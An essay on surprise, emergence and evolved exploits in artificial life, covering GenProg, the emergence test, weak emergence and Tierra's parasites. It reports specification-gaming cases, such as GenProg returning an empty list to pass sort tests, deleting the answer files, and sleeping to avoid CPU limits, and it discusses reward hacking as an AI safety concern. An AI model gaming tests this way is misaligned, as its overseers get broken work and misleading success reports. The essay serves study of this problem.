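# Surprise, creativity and evolved exploits in artificial life

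## What is an evolved exploit, and what was artificial life trying to do?

Artificial life is a field that studies life by building lifelike systems in software, robots or chemistry. Much of its work relies on digital evolution, in which researchers let programs or simulated creatures reproduce with random changes and see what survives. Since the field took shape in the late 1980s, its members have traded stories about results that nobody planned. Some of these results were simply ingenious. Others came from loopholes, where a program or creature did well because of an error in the scoring, the simulator or the hardware. AI safety researchers, who study how AI systems can go wrong and how to prevent it, now cite the loophole stories as evidence that an optimiser produces what people measure, which may differ from what they want.

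A simple example comes from software engineering. *A Genetic Programming Approach to Automated Software Repair*, by Forrest, Nguyen and colleagues, described GenProg in 2009. GenProg is a program that repairs other programs. The user supplies a faulty program and a set of tests, and GenProg evolves altered versions of the program until one passes every test. MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried it on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. The tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg's repaired version always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained no numbers that could be out of order.

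### How an evolutionary algorithm works

GenProg is an evolutionary algorithm, and the basic recipe for these is short. Mitchell and Forrest (1993), in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life*, give it in four steps:

1. Create a population of candidate solutions, usually at random.
2. Calculate a score, called the fitness, for each candidate.
3. Choose which candidates reproduce, favouring those with higher scores, and build a new population from their offspring. The offspring differ from their parents through mutation (random changes) and crossover (swapping parts between two parents).
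4. Go back to step 2.

Each pass through the loop is a generation. The details of step 3 vary. One version discards the worse half of the population and copies the rest. Another gives each candidate offspring in proportion to its score, so a candidate with a score of 8 leaves, on average, twice as many as one with a score of 4.

The fitness function is the rule that produces the score. In GenProg, the candidates are variants of the user's faulty program, mutation deletes, copies or reorders lines of existing code, and the fitness function counts the tests that a variant passes. Some tests trigger the bug, and others check behaviour that the program already gets right and should keep. Only the tests specify what the user wants, so anything the user wants but does not test for has no influence on which variants reproduce.

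The sorting case shows how small the omission can be. A correct sorting program must put the numbers in order, with none larger than the one after it, and must output exactly the numbers that went in. The laboratory tested only for order. A human programmer would never think to drop the numbers, which is presumably why nobody wrote a test for that. But it was easy for GenProg to drop them. In their retrospective, *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, GenProg's developers Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) note that its repairs usually change only one or two lines. A random edit is probably more likely to remove the sorting altogether than to correct it.

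An evolved exploit is an evolved behaviour that scores or reproduces well by using a flaw or unintended feature of the measure, the simulator or the hardware. If the flaw is in the measure, so that the highest scores go to something the experimenter did not want, the fitness function is misspecified. AI safety researchers use the broader term specification gaming (also called reward hacking) for any case in which a system, whether it evolves or learns by another method, satisfies its stated objective but misses the purpose behind it. Goodhart's law, a related idea from economics, is that a measure stops being a good measure when people come under pressure to optimise it.

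GenProg produced a series of exploits. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a 2020 collection of anecdotes by Lehman, Clune and colleagues, describes two more. One experiment compared each program's output with correct answers stored in a set of files. One variant deleted the files, after which it and all its peers received perfect scores. In another project, the fitness function limited the processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever and so used none.

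Westley Weimer, one of the developers, had already told these stories to software engineers in *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (Weimer, 2013), along with a case from GenProg's earliest days. A small web server had a security hole in the code that handled POST requests, the kind a browser sends when it submits a form. The developers supplied five tests of the server's normal functions and one that exposed the hole, and GenProg closed the hole by removing support for POST requests. Weimer compared automated repair to a child who gets into the bath when told to, then says that nobody mentioned washing.

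In that case, GenProg produced a good repair once it had one more test to pass. Weimer drew the general rule that a repair is only as good as the weaker of two things, the technique and the tests. Improving the search does not help if the tests are weaker. He also suggested questions to ask before trusting any test, such as whether an empty program, or one that always crashes, could pass it.

More tests narrow the gap but don't close it. Le Goues and colleagues point out that tests describe only part of what a program should do, and that it is always possible to construct a program that passes them but doesn't do everything it should. They also describe how GenProg fixed a fault in OpenLDAP, a widely used directory server, by deleting a loop that checked very large request tags. The deletion limited the server to tags no higher than 127, which looks similar to removing POST. But OpenLDAP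 defines only 30 tags, so in practice the patched server behaved exactly as it would have with the human developers' own fix. GenProg deleted code and passed the tests in both cases, so calling one an exploit and the other a repair requires knowing what the software is for.

### Two kinds of selection

GenProg's users decide in advance what counts as success, much as a breeder does. Langton (1996), in *A Dynamical Pattern*, describes a breeder who mates the sheep that grow the most wool. The breeder selects from the variety that natural reproduction supplies, and a fitness function automates this selection.

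Researchers who used genetic algorithms, the best-known family of evolutionary algorithms, often said that their programs worked by natural selection. Thomas Ray, a biologist who built an evolving world of self-copying programs called Tierra, disagreed. In *Genetic Algorithms*, Ray (1997) argued that these programs did not work by natural selection, because the designer writes the fitness function and the surrounding software copies the candidates, which do not reproduce themselves.

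In the alternative, implicit selection, nobody assigns a score. The programs or creatures need a limited resource, such as memory, processor time or simulated food, and those that get enough of it survive to reproduce. David Ackley and Michael Littman built a world of this type, which Mitchell and Forrest describe. Simulated agents move around a grid that contains food, predators and hiding places. Each agent inherits two small neural networks, one that rates how good its current situation is and one that picks its next move. The agent learns during its life by adjusting the second network to improve the ratings from the first. It dies if its energy runs out or a predator catches it, and it can reproduce once it has stored enough energy. Ackley and Littman measured how long each population lasted before it went extinct, but they used this to compare experiments, not to decide which agents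 reproduced.

Mitchell and Forrest call fitness "exogenous" when it is an imposed score and "endogenous" when it is implicit, and they name endogenous fitness as a feature that separates many artificial-life models from engineering applications. But Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan, who wanted to understand how learning can guide evolution and had no product in mind, still gave their simulated networks an explicit score, based on how quickly each network guessed the one correct setting of 20 connections out of about a million. Other cases are mixed. Ray (1997) counted the contests between Karl Sims's evolved block creatures as partly natural selection, because each creature's opponent was also evolving and helped determine what would win.

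The difference matters here because researchers who set an exogenous score specify a goal, so others can tell when a program misses it. With the sorting program, anyone can compare the test with its purpose and see which condition the laboratory left out. Ackley and Littman gave their agents no task, so an agent that had survived because of a bug in the grid code would not have failed at one. An observer could still call its behaviour an exploit, but only by appealing to what the programmers had meant their world to be like, which programmers rarely write down. Tierra raises the same difficulty with real examples.

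Ray preferred implicit selection because he thought it was more creative. In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, which sets out Tierra's design, he argued that artificial selection can never be as creative as natural selection, because the organisms are not free to invent their own fitness functions. He expected freely evolving creatures to find ways of exploiting one another that no designer would think of. GenProg's results seem to conflict with the strongest reading of this argument, since its fitness function was very rigid and it still produced solutions its developers had not thought of. But a fixed score does limit what can count as success, which was a serious limit for Ray because he wanted to see diversity arise.

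### Life as it could be

Ray shared the aims of a new field, which the computer scientist Christopher Langton called artificial life. In September 1987 Langton organised the Interdisciplinary Workshop on the Synthesis and Simulation of Living Systems, a five-day meeting at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. About 160 people came, including biologists, physicists, anthropologists and computer scientists. Many of them had been working on similar problems without knowing of each other.

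All the life that biologists can examine shares a common descent and the same carbon-based chemistry. Langton argues in *Artificial Life* that this makes it hard to tell which of its properties any living thing must have and which are accidents of history on one planet. Alien organisms are unlikely to become available for study, so the remaining option is to make other forms of life. Biology would then cover "life-as-it-could-be" as well as life as we know it. Langton's model was synthetic chemistry, in which chemists learned a great deal about compounds in general by making ones that do not occur in nature.

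Artificial life researchers built systems from the bottom up. A programmer writes rules for many simple parts and no rules for the whole, then watches what the parts do together. Langton explains the idea with flowing water. Physicists can describe the whole flow with the Navier–Stokes equations, but the flow comes from colliding molecules, and a program that simulates only the collisions will also produce it. An ant colony works in a similar way, with no ant in charge. System-level behaviour that arises from simple local rules is called emergence. Langton thought it quite likely that nobody could ever write workable top-down rules for life or intelligence. On that view, the purpose of artificial life was to produce behaviour that the programmer had never specified, although this leaves open how to recognise genuine emergence.

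Langton extended the approach to selection. He argued that when organisms in a computer interact in a changing environment, the standard of fitness emerges from their collective activity, so no person has to supply it. He credited Ray and the computer designer Danny Hillis, among others, with working out how to do this. The result was a "nature" inside the machine, and he did not expect to be able to predict its course.

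By the early 1990s engineers were applying the same algorithms to circuit design, factory scheduling and weather prediction, and they wanted a good circuit or a good forecast. Toffoli (2000), in *What you always wanted to know about genetic algorithms*, judged that the method had come to play only a modest role as a design tool. Artificial life, as Langton put it, was "not primarily concerned with building systems that reach some sort of solution". Its researchers were interested in the system's continuing behaviour. If evolution produces an empty list in place of a sorting program, an engineer has a failed repair, but someone who studies evolution has an observation about how selection acts on computer code.

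The two groups overlapped. Stephanie Forrest co-wrote both the 1993 survey of genetic algorithms in artificial life and the 2009 paper on GenProg. She and Weimer also co-wrote the 2020 collection of anecdotes with many others, so the same people have approved more than one version of the empty list story. In his 2013 talk, Weimer presented it as a lesson in test quality for people who write tests. The 2020 collection, which is about the creativity of evolution, includes it under the title "Creative Program Repair". In AI safety, it is a textbook example of specification gaming and serves as a warning.

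The program that returned an empty list is the same in all three settings, so what decided whether people saw it, and the more famous cases, as a discovery, a bug or a warning? One possible answer is that researchers in a field that prized surprise were inclined to celebrate results that should have worried them. GenProg's history only partly supports this. Lehman and colleagues write about its "creative mischief" with evident affection, but they also report that in every case the researchers changed the fitness function or banned the behaviour, and went on to get working repairs.

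## Why did surprise count as evidence of emergence and creativity?

A sceptic could tell Langton and his colleagues that a computer only follows its program, so the programmer must have put in any lifelike behaviour. Ada Lovelace, an English mathematician, made an early version of this objection in 1843, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never built. She wrote that the engine could not originate anything, but could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

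Lovelace accepted that the engine could produce numbers nobody knew, as long as somebody knew the steps for producing them. Elsewhere in the notes, she mentions about 295 numbers describing irregularities in the Moon's motion. Several astronomers had calculated them, but their results matched exactly in only 101 cases. She attributed most discrepancies of this kind to errors in calculation, which the engine would eliminate.

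Turing (1950) answered Lovelace's objection in a paper on whether machines can think. He thought a better version of it was that a machine can never take us by surprise, which he rejected because machines often surprised him. This was usually because he had not worked out what to expect, or had done so carelessly. He might assume that the voltage at one point matched the voltage at another, forget that he had assumed it, and then be surprised by the result of the experiment. He expected critics to reply that such surprises came from his own mind and reflected no credit on the machine. He answered that finding something surprising takes just as much mental effort when the source is a book or another person.

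Turing thought the underlying mistake was to assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer that took one sixteen-digit number and returned another, and he defied anyone to predict its output for new numbers by studying earlier results.

This shows that a machine can surprise its programmer, but not that the machine originates anything, and Lovelace had already allowed for unknown results. Another problem with the voltage example is that the surprise comes entirely from the experimenter's own error.

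Digital evolution gave researchers a stronger reply because nobody writes the steps that lead to a particular result. The programmer writes rules for copying, mutation and selection, and generations of random changes produce the candidates. Turing had proposed a similar process, in which an experimenter would build a simple "child" machine and improve it by trial and error. Changes to the machine would serve as mutations, and the experimenter's judgement would serve as natural selection.

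The sceptic can still suspect the programmer of steering the result. Someone who hopes to see cooperation may choose a fitness function or simulator setting that favours it, perhaps without noticing. If cooperation then evolves, an outsider can't easily tell how much the programmer contributed. An outcome that nobody wanted or imagined is much harder to attribute to steering. Lehman and colleagues use their anecdotes to make this argument, and conclude that a good digital model of evolution can produce more than its makers hoped for or assumed.

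By this reasoning, an evolved exploit is excellent evidence because it defeats the programmer's purpose, so nobody suspects the programmer of planting it. But programmers can also put things into a program by accident. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's test for sorted output accepted an empty list from the start. When GenProg produced a program that returned an empty list, Lovelace might well have said that it was following the laboratory's orders.

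### The emergence test

By the late 1990s artificial life researchers were using the word "emergence" so freely that some of their colleagues objected. In *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life* (1999), Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère compared their field with a bank. When the bank's accounting program behaves oddly, the programmer prepares to debug it, but a researcher who sees simulated agents do something odd may record it as emergent behaviour and never look for the cause.

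They feared that this habit would bring the subject into disrepute. Since the field had no accepted definition of emergence, they borrowed an approach from Turing, who had replaced the question of whether machines think with a practical test. Their own test involves a designer and an observer, who may be the same person, and it has three conditions:

1. Design. The designer builds the system by describing local interactions between its components, in a language L1.
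2. Observation. The observer knows the design fully, but describes the behaviour of the whole running system in a language L2.
3. Surprise. The two languages differ, and the observer cannot readily see how the interactions in L1 cause the behaviour in L2, and so feels surprise.

A "language" here is closer to a vocabulary than to a programming language. For a simulated flock of birds, L1 has terms like "neighbour" and "steer towards", and L2 has terms like "flock".

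The observer must know the design, which rules out the surprise of a visitor who simply hasn't read the program. Ronald and colleagues also point out that people are easily surprised, as any novice magician can confirm. What matters is whether the surprise lasts once the observer tries to connect the two descriptions. They applied the test to four systems:

| System | What the designer specified | What the observer saw | Verdict |
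|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated wasps | Each wasp moves around a three-dimensional grid and places bricks according to a lookup table of nearby brick patterns | Elaborate nests that look like real ones | Emergent |
| Langton's ant | An ant on a grid turns left on a black cell and right on a white one, and switches the colour of each cell it lands on | A "highway", a repeating track that extends indefinitely | Emergent |
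| Simulated birds | Each bird avoids crowding its neighbours, matches their heading and stays close to them | A flock that parts around an obstacle and reunites | Emergent in 1987, but no longer |
| Wall-following robot | The robot avoids obstacles and seeks walls | The robot drives along a wall | Not emergent |

Although their program had not changed, the simulated birds stopped counting as emergent because computer animators had used the technique so widely since 1987 that it no longer surprised anyone. Ronald and colleagues accepted this, and said that the diagnosis of emergence depends on how sophisticated the observer is.

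Luc Steels, who described the wall-following robot in 1994, called its behaviour emergent because neither of its two component behaviours uses the robot's distance from the wall. Ronald and colleagues disagreed. They accepted that the vocabulary used to describe the component behaviours differs from the vocabulary used to describe wall following, but they thought anyone who knew about the two behaviours would expect the robot to follow walls.

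All four verdicts are the reactions of three people, who did not consult other observers. Their test includes no procedure for settling a dispute like the one with Steels. They did mention that researchers who see emergence as a departure from expectations would want to write those expectations down before diagnosing emergence. A reader could then at least check a claimed surprise against a record.

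### Surprise in engineering

Ronald and Sipper, two of the three authors, then considered products that people have to rely on. Their paper for the 2000 artificial life conference, *Engineering, Emergent Engineering, and Artificial Life*, begins with a bridge design that Pablo Funes and Jordan Pollack had evolved. The structure is stable but has no recognisable pillars, arches or cables, and Ronald and Sipper doubt that their readers would trust their lives to it.

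"Surprise versus Unsurprise: Implications of Emergence in Robotics" distinguishes three degrees of surprise. Classical engineers want "unsurprise". For example, an engineer who lays out a motel from prefabricated rooms has theories that predict how the building will behave, and tries to eliminate any surprise that arises. Engineers who use neural networks or evolutionary algorithms have to settle for "unsurprising surprise": the product works, nobody can fully explain how, and everyone is used to this. "Surprising surprise" leaves the observer completely bewildered.

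One example of a bad surprise is an imaginary face scanner for a city hall. Its neural network recognises 98.5% of faces in laboratory tests, but only 2.3% on its first day at the entrance. The engineer works out that the lighting is different, but cannot explain the failure in terms of neurons and connection weights, and can only retrain the network on site.

Ronald and Sipper's (2001) sequel about robots, *Surprise versus unsurprise*, contrasts a mail cart that follows painted lines with a litter-collecting robot that an engineer has evolved. Anyone who understands geometry and has some experience with such carts can predict where the cart will go. The evolved robot clears 72% of the litter along strange paths, and even the engineer can only guess why it takes them. To make it work in a different building, the engineer has to evolve it again.

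The 2000 paper advises companies to review a product's testing stringently before selling it if it contains any technology that passes the emergence test. It cites anti-lock brakes that failed dangerously after reaching the market, and the Apple Newton, a handheld computer widely mocked for its handwriting recognition. The paper says that "surprising surprise" in engineering is almost always nasty. But it also says that researchers who hope to create new forms of life are looking for exactly this kind of surprise, because a truly new form of life would astonish people.

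For Ronald and Sipper, whether surprise was good or bad depended on whether anyone would have to rely on the result. They presented this warning at an artificial life conference, to the audience most likely to enjoy surprises.

### The test applied to the empty list

GenProg's empty list meets the design condition, with code edits as the vocabulary of the design language, L1. Candidate repairs do not interact with one another as wasps and birds do, but this may not disqualify the example, because Ronald and Sipper judged that evolved robots passed the test, with sensor readings and motor actions as the design language. Sipper (2013), in *Commentary on "Genetic Programming and Emergence"*, also related the test to genetic programming, the evolution of computer programs, which GenProg uses.

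The result also meets the observation condition, because people described it by what the program did, which was to return an empty list and pass every test. The researchers had written the tests themselves but missed one of their consequences. As Turing argued, knowing the rules does not mean knowing everything that follows from them.

The surprise condition is harder to judge. Lehman and colleagues include the empty list in a collection of surprises, and it presumably surprised the laboratory at first. The surprise can't have lasted long, because the loophole is obvious once someone points it out. The empty list fails the standard that Ronald and colleagues applied to the wall-following robot. A more generous observer might pass it, impressed that random edits had produced the shortcut at all.

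Neither verdict depends on whether the program sorts numbers. If GenProg had repaired the program correctly through edits that nobody could follow, the repair would easily pass the emergence test. A correct repair that any programmer would have written would fail it, as the empty list does. Ronald and Sipper likewise classify neural networks of the face scanner's type as emergent, and that label would still apply if the scanner recognised almost nobody.

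This gap comes from the test's two languages. Ronald and Sipper note that experimenters usually state a fitness function in L2, the language of observed behaviour. The sorting tests were stated in L2 because they checked the program's output. The laboratory's actual purpose appears in neither the code edits nor the tests. Someone has to compare the behaviour with that unwritten purpose to spot an exploit, and the emergence test doesn't include this step. The omission isn't a fault in a test for emergence, but it means researchers could correctly label a result emergent without asking whether it was useful.

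Sipper was commenting on an article by Wolfgang Banzhaf, whose examples of emergence in genetic programming include repetitive patterns in the code and bloat, in which evolved programs grow longer and longer. Nobody had explicitly selected for these features, whereas the laboratory's fitness function rewarded the empty list. The kind of rigorous testing that Ronald and Sipper recommended might have caught the empty list, but only with new tests or a person reading the code, because GenProg's output had already passed the existing tests.

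### Does surprise only measure ignorance?

If an observer's surprise fades once someone explains the result, it may have shown only that the observer had not thought hard enough. Ronald and colleagues quote the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who asked whether robots surprise their designers because the designers' analysis fell short or for some other reason.

Lehman and colleagues reply with a result from theoretical computer science that, for many programs, nobody can predict the outcome without running the program. The philosopher Mark Bedau had already based a definition of emergence on a similar idea, and his definition does not refer to an observer. In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) considers a system of many small parts and a rule for how they change from one moment to the next. He calls a large-scale state of the system weakly emergent if it follows from the rule and the external conditions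 but can be derived only by simulation, which means applying the rule step by step until the state appears. The external conditions include the starting arrangement and any chance events.

Bedau's main illustration is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which runs on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive at the previous step, and a living cell survives only if two or three of them were. A square block of four living cells never changes, which anyone can confirm by checking the rule once. The R pentomino, a pattern of five living cells, grows irregularly and scatters debris across the grid, and Bedau knew of no way to tell whether it would grow for ever except by running it. It settles down after 1,103 steps in a region of 51 by 109 cells, and this limit on its growth is weakly emergent.

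For Bedau, whether a result is emergent depends on which derivations of it exist, not on whether anyone finds it surprising or has even heard of it. He argues that even an ideal calculator with superhuman speed would have to go through the steps. He adds that Game of Life patterns can be arranged into a general-purpose computer, so no algorithm can work out, for every starting pattern, whether it will ever stabilise.

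Weakly emergent behaviour can even match what researchers expect. Bedau describes a model by Norman Packard in which agents search a grid for resources and pass on the genes that control their behaviour. Experiments with fixed mutation rates had shown that populations did best when the rate was just below a critical band, roughly 0.001 to 0.01. Bedau and his colleagues then let the mutation rate itself evolve. They expected it to fall towards this band, and it did. When they scrambled all the behavioural genes partway through a run, mutation rates rose while the population relearned how to find resources, then fell again. Bedau counts these patterns as weakly emergent although they fitted his hypothesis. In his later paper *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, he mentions the 1999 test as a subjective view and leaves it out of his classification of the main kinds of emergence.

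Some philosophers doubt that Bedau's definition of weak emergence is independent of the observer. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports Wilson's (2013) objection that a definition based on what people cannot derive can only concern knowledge. Bedau (2008) had already argued, in *Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?*, that weak emergence is a complex pattern of causes in nature and exists whether or not anyone studies it. This argument defends the definition better than its use, because a researcher who calls a result weakly emergent is often relying on the fact that nobody has yet found a shortcut for deriving it, and somebody still might.

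The definition separates two facts about the empty list. Anyone could have worked out that an empty list passes the laboratory's test by reading the test, without running GenProg. But probably only a simulation could show whether a particular run would arrive at the empty list, because that depends on which random edits the run tried. The objection from ignorance is therefore right about the flaw in the test, but much weaker as an account of the search that exposed it.

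Lehman and colleagues ask readers to give the original experimenters some leeway before judging them careless, because hindsight bias leads people to overestimate how predictable an event was once they know that it happened. That is fair, but it doesn't show that the result was unpredictable. The collection also offers little evidence for checking the experimenters' reports of surprise. The organisers asked researchers for anecdotes, received 90 submissions and published 32 as a "greatest hits". These show that digital evolution has surprised experts across many different systems, but not how often it does so.

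Even when surprise comes from ignorance, it may help people see what they overlooked. Someone astonished by a perfect score has probably just discovered that the fitness function is misspecified. The laboratory's staff could have anticipated this by thinking about empty lists, but they evidently hadn't, and they learned from GenProg's result which condition was missing.

### Effective for whom?

Being new or hard to predict is not enough to make something creative. Gershenson (2021), in *Emergence in artificial life*, provides an extreme example. He notes that researchers still have no agreed definition of emergence, and suggests treating it as information that is present at one scale and absent at another. To measure it he uses Claude Shannon's formula for information:

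E = −K Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of each of n possible symbols, and K = 1/log₂ n keeps the result between 0 and 1. A sequence that repeats one symbol scores 0. A series of fair coin tosses, which nobody would call creative, scores 1, the maximum for emergence, because earlier tosses give no information about later ones.

Lehman and colleagues use what they call the "standard definition" of creativity, which requires a product to be both original and effective. Coin tosses don't meet it because they don't accomplish anything. Biological evolution easily does, since it has produced, for example, several different kinds of working wings.

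Biologists can call a wing effective because it lets an animal fly, without asking what anybody wanted. When an experimenter writes a fitness function, "effective" could mean either getting a high score or achieving what the experimenter wanted. Lehman and colleagues describe an evolved lens system that scored twice as well as designs earlier researchers had thought were probably optimal. It met the formal specification, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. The empty list likewise passed the laboratory's test but was useless for sorting numbers. Its originality is also doubtful, because any programmer can write a program that returns nothing, so it was new only compared with what the laboratory expected.

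Lehman and colleagues defend the word "creative" by comparing exploits to legal loopholes, which people credit lawyers for finding. But a lawyer's loophole is effective for a client, even if it appals the legislators who wrote the law. GenProg was used only for the laboratory's benefit, and the laboratory got a broken program that returned an empty list. That result can still count as creative if "effective" means leaving more offspring, as it does in biology. Lehman and colleagues use this biological sense to explain why evolution is creative, but they put GenProg's failures under a heading about program repair, where most readers will assume that something was repaired.

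Open-ended evolution, a goal of artificial life research, keeps producing new forms without heading for a fixed target. *On Creativity and Open-Endedness (2024)* calls its relationship to creativity "largely unclear". The word "effective" is less ambiguous in a system with implicit selection, such as Tierra. Ray gave his programs no task, so a program could be effective only by surviving and copying itself.

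## What evolved in Tierra, and can there be an exploit where no goal was set?

Ray was a tropical ecologist at the University of Delaware who wanted to experiment on evolution, which is far too slow in nature. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) counts a system as living if it copies itself and is capable of open-ended evolution. It adds that synthetic life should evolve structures or processes that its creator had not designed or even thought of.

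Self-copying was central to Ray's case that natural selection is more creative than artificial selection, because programs that copy themselves need no outside rule for choosing which ones to copy. He dismissed simulations with fixed genes and fixed fitness functions as "dead ended, not alive". In *Digital Darwinism* (1992), an article in the University of Delaware's magazine, Messenger, he said that a researcher who defines one gene for offence and another for defence will get a little arms race between them, but "you only get back what you set up".

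### How Tierra works

Tierra (Spanish for "Earth") is a virtual computer that runs as a program on a real one. Its inhabitants are short programs, or "creatures", that compete for processor time and for space in memory, which Ray called the "soup". In most of his experiments, the soup had room for about 60,000 instructions. Because the creatures can run only on the virtual computer, they can't spread to other machines.

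Ray wrote the first creature by hand. This "ancestor" is 80 instructions long and can only copy itself. It finds the addresses of its beginning and end, subtracts them to get its length, and reserves a block of memory that long. Its copy procedure, a separate section of code, then copies the creature into the new block one instruction at a time. Finally, the ancestor executes an instruction named "divide", which gives the copy its own simulated processor, and goes back to reserve another block.

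Many computer scientists assumed that machine code could not evolve, because almost any random change to an ordinary program breaks it. Ray suspected that the cause was the number of possible instructions, which can run into the billions because numbers such as addresses form part of the code. DNA, by comparison, has only 64 three-letter words. Ray therefore gave Tierra only 32 instructions, none containing a number. Every pattern of five bits is a valid instruction, so flipping a bit always turns one instruction into another.

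Without numbers, a creature can't contain a command like "jump to address 5,072". Ray used templates instead, an idea he took from the way molecules recognise one another by shape. Two of the 32 instructions, NOP 0 and NOP 1, do nothing when executed, and creatures use rows of them as markers. A jump instruction followed by 0001 sends the processor to the nearest 1110, the complementary pattern. Markers and the patterns that refer to them take up 48 of the ancestor's 80 instructions.

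A creature can write only in its own block and the block it has reserved for its offspring, but it can read and run any other creature's code. Ray compared this to a cell's semi-permeable membrane.

What Ray called the slicer gives each creature a turn on the processor, in rotation. The reaper starts killing creatures when the soup is about 80% full. Newborn creatures join the bottom of the reaper's queue, and the creature at the top, usually the oldest, dies next. A creature that makes an error can move up a place. Two of the instructions are hard to execute correctly, and a creature that succeeds with one of them can move down a place. The reaper frees a dead creature's memory but leaves its code in place.

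The system also supplies the mutations. It flips one randomly chosen bit in the soup for about every 10,000 instructions that the creatures execute. It also flips one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions that they copy, so roughly 3% to 8% of the ancestor's offspring contain a copying error. Instructions also misfire occasionally. For example, an instruction that should add 1 to a number may add 2 or nothing.

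### The first run

Ray first ran Tierra successfully on the night of 3 January 1990, on a laptop in his bedroom. According to Steven Levy's *Artificial Life: The Quest for a New Creation* (1992), Ray did not expect much. Researchers at Los Alamos had warned him that getting evolution out of such a system could take years. He had written the ancestor only to test the simulator, but he told Levy that he "never had to write another creature".

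Ray watched a bar chart of the number of creatures of each length. Copies of the ancestor fill the soup after about 400,000 instructions, or two minutes at the laptop's speed of 12 million instructions an hour. A mutant with 79 instructions then overtook the ancestor through ordinary selection for efficiency, since shorter creatures take less time to copy. Later, a bar appeared for creatures with only 45 instructions. Ray thought a creature needed at least sixty or so to copy itself, yet the 45s became as common as the longer creatures, and whenever one population grew, the other shrank.

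Ray shows how a single flipped bit can produce such a creature. In the ancestor, the pattern 1100 at instructions 40 to 43 (counting from 0) marks the start of the copy procedure, and the pattern 1110 at instructions 75 to 78 marks the end of the whole creature.

1. A mutation flips the last bit of instruction 42, which turns NOP 0 into NOP 1. The copy-procedure marker changes from 1100 to 1110 and now looks like an end marker.
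2. The mutant measures itself by searching forward for 1110. It reaches the false end marker at 40 to 43 before the real one.
3. It calculates its length as 45. (The count includes one instruction after the marker, which in the ancestor is a dummy that separates neighbouring creatures.)
4. It reserves a block of 45 and copies instructions 0 to 44 into it, which leaves out the copy procedure.
5. When the offspring comes to reproduce, it calls the code marked 1100. It has no such marker, so the search continues into the surrounding memory, usually for up to 200 to 400 instructions. If there is an ancestor within range, the offspring's processor runs the ancestor's copy procedure, which copies the 45 instructions and returns control to the offspring.

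The 45-instruction creature can't reproduce alone, and Ray called it a parasite. His listing of the ancestor implies that the original mutant also needs a neighbour, because the mutation destroyed its only copy-procedure marker.

The parasite takes nothing directly from its host. Ray compared it to somebody reading a newspaper over your shoulder. But it competes with the host for space, and wins because it is quicker to copy. As hosts become scarce, many parasites fail to find a copy procedure within range. The resulting errors move them up the reaper's queue, they die, and the hosts recover. With mutation switched off, the two populations rose and fell in regular cycles like those ecologists see in predators and prey.

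All this took about ten minutes. Later runs differed in detail, but parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions. Ray told Levy that this was what he had wanted in his "wildest dreams", but that he hadn't written the ancestor with this outcome in mind.

### Hosts fight back

In some runs, creatures with 79 instructions dominated for long periods. Parasites kept appearing during these periods but failed to spread. Ray tested one of these 79-instruction strains by placing a 45-instruction parasite between two of its members. The parasite reproduced for a while and then vanished, although it could live alongside the ancestor indefinitely.

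One form of immunity disrupts the parasite's memory. Ray (1993) explains in *Synthetic Life* that the ancestor measures itself only once, then keeps its location and length in its processor for all later copies. Immune hosts have copy code that fails to preserve this information, so a parasite that runs the code loses its record of what to copy. The hosts avoid this by measuring themselves again before every copy, which takes extra processor time. Some parasites then evolved to remeasure themselves too, and the immunity stopped working against them.

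One 51-instruction parasite was able to live alongside Ray's immune 79-instruction organisms. It differed from a 45-instruction parasite only in that seven instructions of unknown origin had replaced instruction 39. Ray tried fourteen other 51-instruction parasites, and none could invade.

Other hosts evolved into what Ray called hyper-parasites. One had 80 instructions, like the ancestor, but 19 of them were different. When a parasite runs this creature's copy procedure, the code ends by jumping to the hyper-parasite's own reproduction loop instead of returning control to the parasite. The loop measures the hyper-parasite and stores its location and length in the parasite's processor, which from then on copies the hyper-parasite. Ray compared this to a neighbour rerouting your electricity supply to another house while you go on paying the bill.

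The hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction. Nearly all the survivors were close relatives, and creatures with 61 instructions appeared that could reproduce only in groups. To return to its own beginning, such a creature jumps to a marker at the end of the creature before it in memory, and the processor then runs on into the start of the creature that jumped. Ray thought these creatures had an advantage because they were shorter. Their markers had shrunk from four instructions to three, which left only eight possible patterns, and jumping to one another's markers helped them manage with so few.

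A creature with just 27 instructions could sit in the gap between neighbours, capture the processor as it crossed, and insert its own location and length. Ray called these creatures cheaters. He told Levy that when the parasites died out, after about 550 million instructions, he thought he would never see them again because the hyper-parasites' defence seemed "ironclad".

Words like "parasite" and "cheater" fit the mechanisms well, but Ray warned that biologists would tend to see in Tierra what they already knew from nature. He expected them to take longer to notice anything peculiar to digital life.

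### Twenty-two instructions

Ray also measured how efficient the creatures became. When he gave small creatures an advantage and set the mutation rate as high as the population could safely tolerate, the ancestor's descendants shrank to between 22 and 30 instructions, sometimes within 300 million instructions of running time. Different runs got stuck at different lengths. The shortest creature that could copy itself without help had 22 instructions and made its first copy in 146 steps, compared with 839 for the ancestor, a 5.75-fold improvement.

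In Kevin Kelly's book *Out of Control*, Ray recalls expecting evolution to shrink the ancestor to perhaps 75 instructions, and being "completely baffled" the next morning by a 22-instruction creature that wasn't a parasite. He posted its basic algorithm online, and an MIT student who tried to recreate it by hand could not get below 31 instructions.

The listing shows one way the creature saves space. Its fourth instruction is "divide", which fails at first because there is no copy to separate. The error may move the creature one place closer to death in the reaper's queue, but it does no worse harm. The creature then measures and copies itself, returns to its beginning and runs the same instruction again, this time successfully. Ray had made errors survivable so that mutants would not crash the system, and this creature's design depends on that tolerance.

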